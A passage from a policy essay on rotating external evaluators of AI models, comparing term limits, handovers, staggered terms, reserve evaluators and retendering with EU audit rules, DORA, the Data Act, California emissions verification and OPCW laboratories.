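A rotation or multi-supplier rule can apply only to suppliers that have substitutes, such as evaluators and the providers of test environments, grading models and, after release, hosting. The developer of a closed model has no substitute, but the rule could require it to give each new evaluator at least as much access as the previous one had. The EU's code of practice offers a starting point for this requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's examples of adequate access include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

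A rule that only counts suppliers can miss dependencies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to check for concentration risk before buying technology for a critical function. They must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they would have several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts. DORA requires them to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but not to hire a second supplier.

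A regulator could ask AI evaluators for similar registers. If two evaluators of a model relied on the same grading model or cyber range, the regulator could make one of them switch. This would remove the shared weakness and cost less than replacing an evaluator.

### How to count the term

Unlike the EU's audit rule, which is based on years, one DORA requirement is based on the number of tests. Some financial companies must let testers attack their systems as real criminals would. A company that uses its own staff for this must hire outside testers every three tests.

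A rotation limit counted in releases would track how much work an evaluator and developer have done together better than one counted in years, but a developer could manipulate it. Under a limit of 12 releases, a developer with six releases a year would change evaluator after two years, and a developer with two releases a year would change after six years. Either could remove a strict evaluator sooner by splitting a release into several minor versions, or keep a lenient one longer by calling a new model an update.

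A term measured in years is harder to manipulate, but a developer could still wait out a strict evaluator by commissioning little work from it. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to arrange occasional assessments when they expect favourable findings. A term in years should therefore include a minimum number of assessments.

As of September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports* barred a company from using the same verifier for more than six years in a row and made it wait at least three years before hiring that verifier again. The six years began with the first contract for any outside check of the same operations, even if the verifier was not yet accredited, and a change of owner didn't restart them. The California Air Resources Board has since proposed amending this section in its *Proposed Regulation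 Order*. A similar AI rule would count an embedded pilot towards the evaluator's term, so that a developer couldn't extend the relationship by calling the first two years a trial.

### Who may grant an exception

Under the European Union's audit regulation, only the audit regulator can grant a company the exceptional two-year extension, and the company must meet the conditions for a public tender or a joint audit. The regulator also decides when an auditor's term began if a merger makes the date unclear.

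The EU's code of practice for AI is much looser, because it excuses a developer that looks for an evaluator and can't find one. A developer that wants to avoid an evaluation has little reason to look hard. Under a rotation rule, a regulator or an independent fund should decide on exceptions, limit each one to a single release and publish the reasons.

Early dismissals need similar scrutiny, because a developer could otherwise end an unwelcome evaluator's term whenever it liked. In auditing, the regulator receives an explanation when a company dismisses its auditor mid-term or the auditor resigns.

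### What the outgoing evaluator hands over

Article 18 of the European Union's audit regulation requires a departing auditor to hand over a file consisting mainly of its past reports. The auditor must be able to prove to the regulator that it passed them on. A separate article requires auditors to keep their main records for at least five years.

An AI evaluator would have to hand over more, because its scores depend on how it ran the tests. The new evaluator would need the tasks, a working copy of the environment, the grading software with its settings, and the full logs. A list of what the developer refused to provide would also help it ask again or warn readers about the same gaps.

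Developers may resist such transfers. Charnock and colleagues note that a court could force an evaluator to disclose incident reports and other documents that a developer had shared with it. The new evaluator could instead read the most sensitive records at the developer's offices. The first contract should also give whoever pays for the tasks the right to pass them on to the next evaluator.

The handover could also pass on the old evaluator's blind spots. To limit this, the new evaluator could write its own test plan before opening the file, then use the file to look for gaps. In California, companies can often have a less intensive check in some years, but must have a full one after changing verifier. A new AI evaluator's first assessment should likewise be complete, rather than an update of its predecessor's.

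### How long the two should overlap

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies' contracts for critical technology to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. The period must be "adequate", but DORA does not set a length. The company must also have a written exit plan, identify alternatives, and test the plan before it needs to use it.

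Under the European Union's Data Act, a cloud supplier can require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer, and must then complete the switch within 30 days while keeping the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers can't charge for switching.

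These rights should help an evaluator that rents ordinary cloud servers, but probably not one that needs a pre-release model. The switching rules exclude test versions that a supplier offers for a limited time, and a developer could argue that a pre-release model is one. The ban on switching charges excludes many custom-built services, which might include a purpose-built cyber range. Cloud suppliers don't have to hand over trade secrets.

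An overlap of a fixed number of days would also suit AI evaluation poorly. If a developer released six models a year at even intervals, a 30-day overlap would include a release only about half the time. The overlap should last until both evaluators have tested the same model.

### When there is no qualified successor

If no qualified successor exists, the developer could delay the release, proceed without an evaluation or keep its current evaluator. A delay would give the developer the strongest reason to search, but would let a shortage of evaluators block a safe model. Keeping the current evaluator for one more release is usually better than having none. In the earlier hypothetical example, even an evaluator in its twelfth year found and reported about half of all serious faults. The regulator could grant the extension only if a second organisation reviews the work.

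Starting each developer's term on a different date can prevent some shortages of evaluators. The EU's staggered deadlines for audit rotation, in 2020 and 2023, spread out the demand for new auditors. If an AI rule started every developer's three-year term on the same day, the developers would all later compete for the same few replacements. A test that only one organisation can perform should be exempt from the rule until a second one qualifies.

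### Three evaluators on staggered terms

Suppose a developer releases six models a year, and a regulator appoints three evaluators for three years each and assigns two of them to every release. Each of the three possible pairs tests two releases a year, so each evaluator tests four. The table shows how long each evaluator has served if one leaves every year and if all three leave together.

| Year | Position A | Position B | Position C | All three replaced together |
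|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third year | Second year | First year | All in first year |
| 2 | First year (new) | Third year | Second year | All in second year |
| 3 | Second year | First year (new) | Third year | All in third year |
| 4 | Third year | Second year | First year (new) | All in first year (new) |

With staggered terms, one evaluator is always in its third year, and two newcomers never test a release by themselves. If all three evaluators change together, only newcomers test the developer's models for one year in every three. The regulator could start the staggering by giving the first three evaluators terms of one, two and three years, and the full pattern would be in place from the third year.

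The earlier model of the fast learner gives a rough estimate of the benefit of staggering. In it, an evaluator finds 40% of serious faults in its first year, 72% in its second and 78% in its third. If two evaluators' misses were independent, two newcomers would together find 64% of serious faults, while staggered pairs would find 88% on average. If the correlation between their misses were 0.44, the figures would be 53% and 79%. Staggering therefore prevents the very weak year when both evaluators are new, without changing the length of anyone's term.

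The larger cost comes from using two evaluators per release, because the developer's six releases a year would need 12 full evaluations instead of six. Each yearly handover would also add two smaller runs on anchor tasks. The new evaluator would do one on the last model its predecessor tested and the other on the next model, using the predecessor's environment. If a full evaluation cost $500,000 and an anchor run $100,000, the yearly bill would rise from $3 million to $6.2 million. Repeating the anchor runs to rule out chance would add more.

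The number of organisations is a tighter limit. One evaluator starts each year, so a three-year term followed by a three-year break requires six organisations. A one-year break would require only four, but the same four would keep returning. Of the kinds of test examined earlier, only tests of resistance to misuse clearly have six active organisations, and that count includes government institutes.

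### A reserve evaluator

A cheaper option is to have one main evaluator test all six releases and pay a second to test one of them each year. This requires seven full evaluations and keeps the second evaluator ready to take over.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar reserve of laboratories. It can ask them to analyse samples from inspections or suspected attacks, but it doesn't reveal which ones it used, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Each laboratory must normally take at least one proficiency test a year. To qualify, it needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries. Four of the laboratories are temporarily suspended, so they can't receive real samples.

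About 14% of the OPCW's laboratories were therefore unavailable at that time. If AI evaluators failed as often, a developer with one reserve would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding it unqualified when needed. With two reserves that failed independently, the chance that both were unqualified would be about 2%. California's system is less demanding. CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting* explains that verifiers renew their accreditation every three years. A three-year-old certificate would be weak evidence that an AI evaluator could test the newest models.

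The yearly test can also discourage the main evaluator from hiding faults. If the regulator picks the release at random after the main evaluator has reported, the reserve has up to a one-in-six chance of exposing a single hidden fault. But this design doesn't limit how long the main evaluator can keep the job. The reserve also needs six years to test as many releases as the main evaluator tests in one, so it would have much to learn if it took over.

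### Retendering without a ban

Another option is to hold a new competition every three years but let the current evaluator bid. This keeps the number of full evaluations at six a year and requires handover runs only when a new evaluator wins. The European Union's audit rules show how to keep such a competition from becoming a formality. A company's audit committee must recommend at least two candidates, justify its preference and consider any published inspection findings about the bidders.

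The *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), which consultants carried out for the European Commission, found that costs fell for most companies that had not previously held regular tenders. This suggests that competition can lower prices without a ban on reappointment, although the reform introduced rotation at the same time.

Retendering protects independence less than a strict term limit does. In the earlier rent example, an evaluator earns one unit of extra profit a year. At the end of a term it can't renew, it has no future profit at stake. With a 70% chance of winning each new three-year term, it has about 3.5 units at stake, compared with nine if it can expect to stay indefinitely. The evaluator therefore has a strong reason to please the developer just before the tender if the developer picks the winner. Having a regulator choose instead largely removes that reason, while letting a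 good evaluator stay on and keep its knowledge of the developer.

| Design | Full evaluations a year | Anchor runs a year | Organisations needed | Limit on tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent evaluator | 6 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Three on staggered terms | 12 | 2 | 6 with a three-year break | Three years |
| Main evaluator and reserve | 7 | 0 until the reserve takes over | 2 | None |
| Retendering every three years | 6 | 2 when the evaluator changes | At least 2 bidders | Only if the current evaluator loses |

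The reserve is probably the best first step for tests that only two or three organisations can run. Staggered terms make sense once there are enough evaluators, and retendering suits a system where a regulator already appoints the evaluators.

### Signs of failure

To measure whether handovers reduce detection, a regulator could plant known flaws in test models. Suppose departing evaluators find 80% of the flaws and newcomers find 60%. That gap would be hard to attribute to chance if each group were tested on 100 flaws, but chance could easily explain it if each were tested on 20. Some decline in the first year is normal. If newcomers are still well behind in their second year, the handover is inadequate or the term is too short.

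Scores can also stop being comparable when the anchor tasks are out of date or give widely different results in the old and new environments. The regulator should then postpone the next change of evaluator until new anchors are ready, because another change would make scores even harder to compare.

Repeated waivers of the rule could mean that evaluators are scarce or that developers don't want new ones. If every developer needs waivers for the same kind of test, the regulator should fund more evaluators or suspend the rule for that test. If one developer keeps needing waivers while its competitors find replacements, the regulator should take over that developer's search for a new evaluator.

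To judge whether a rotation rule for AI evaluation works, it would be better to count the new appointments that go to organisations that have never worked with the developer than to count all changes of evaluator, because the same few organisations may be taking turns. The European Commission's study found that more than half of the companies it examined changed auditor between 2016 and 2020, but few moved to a different type of firm. The EU's audit regulators must report on their market, including how concentrated it is, at least every three years. AI evaluation would need more frequent reports, since an evaluator's three-year term could end before the first one appeared.
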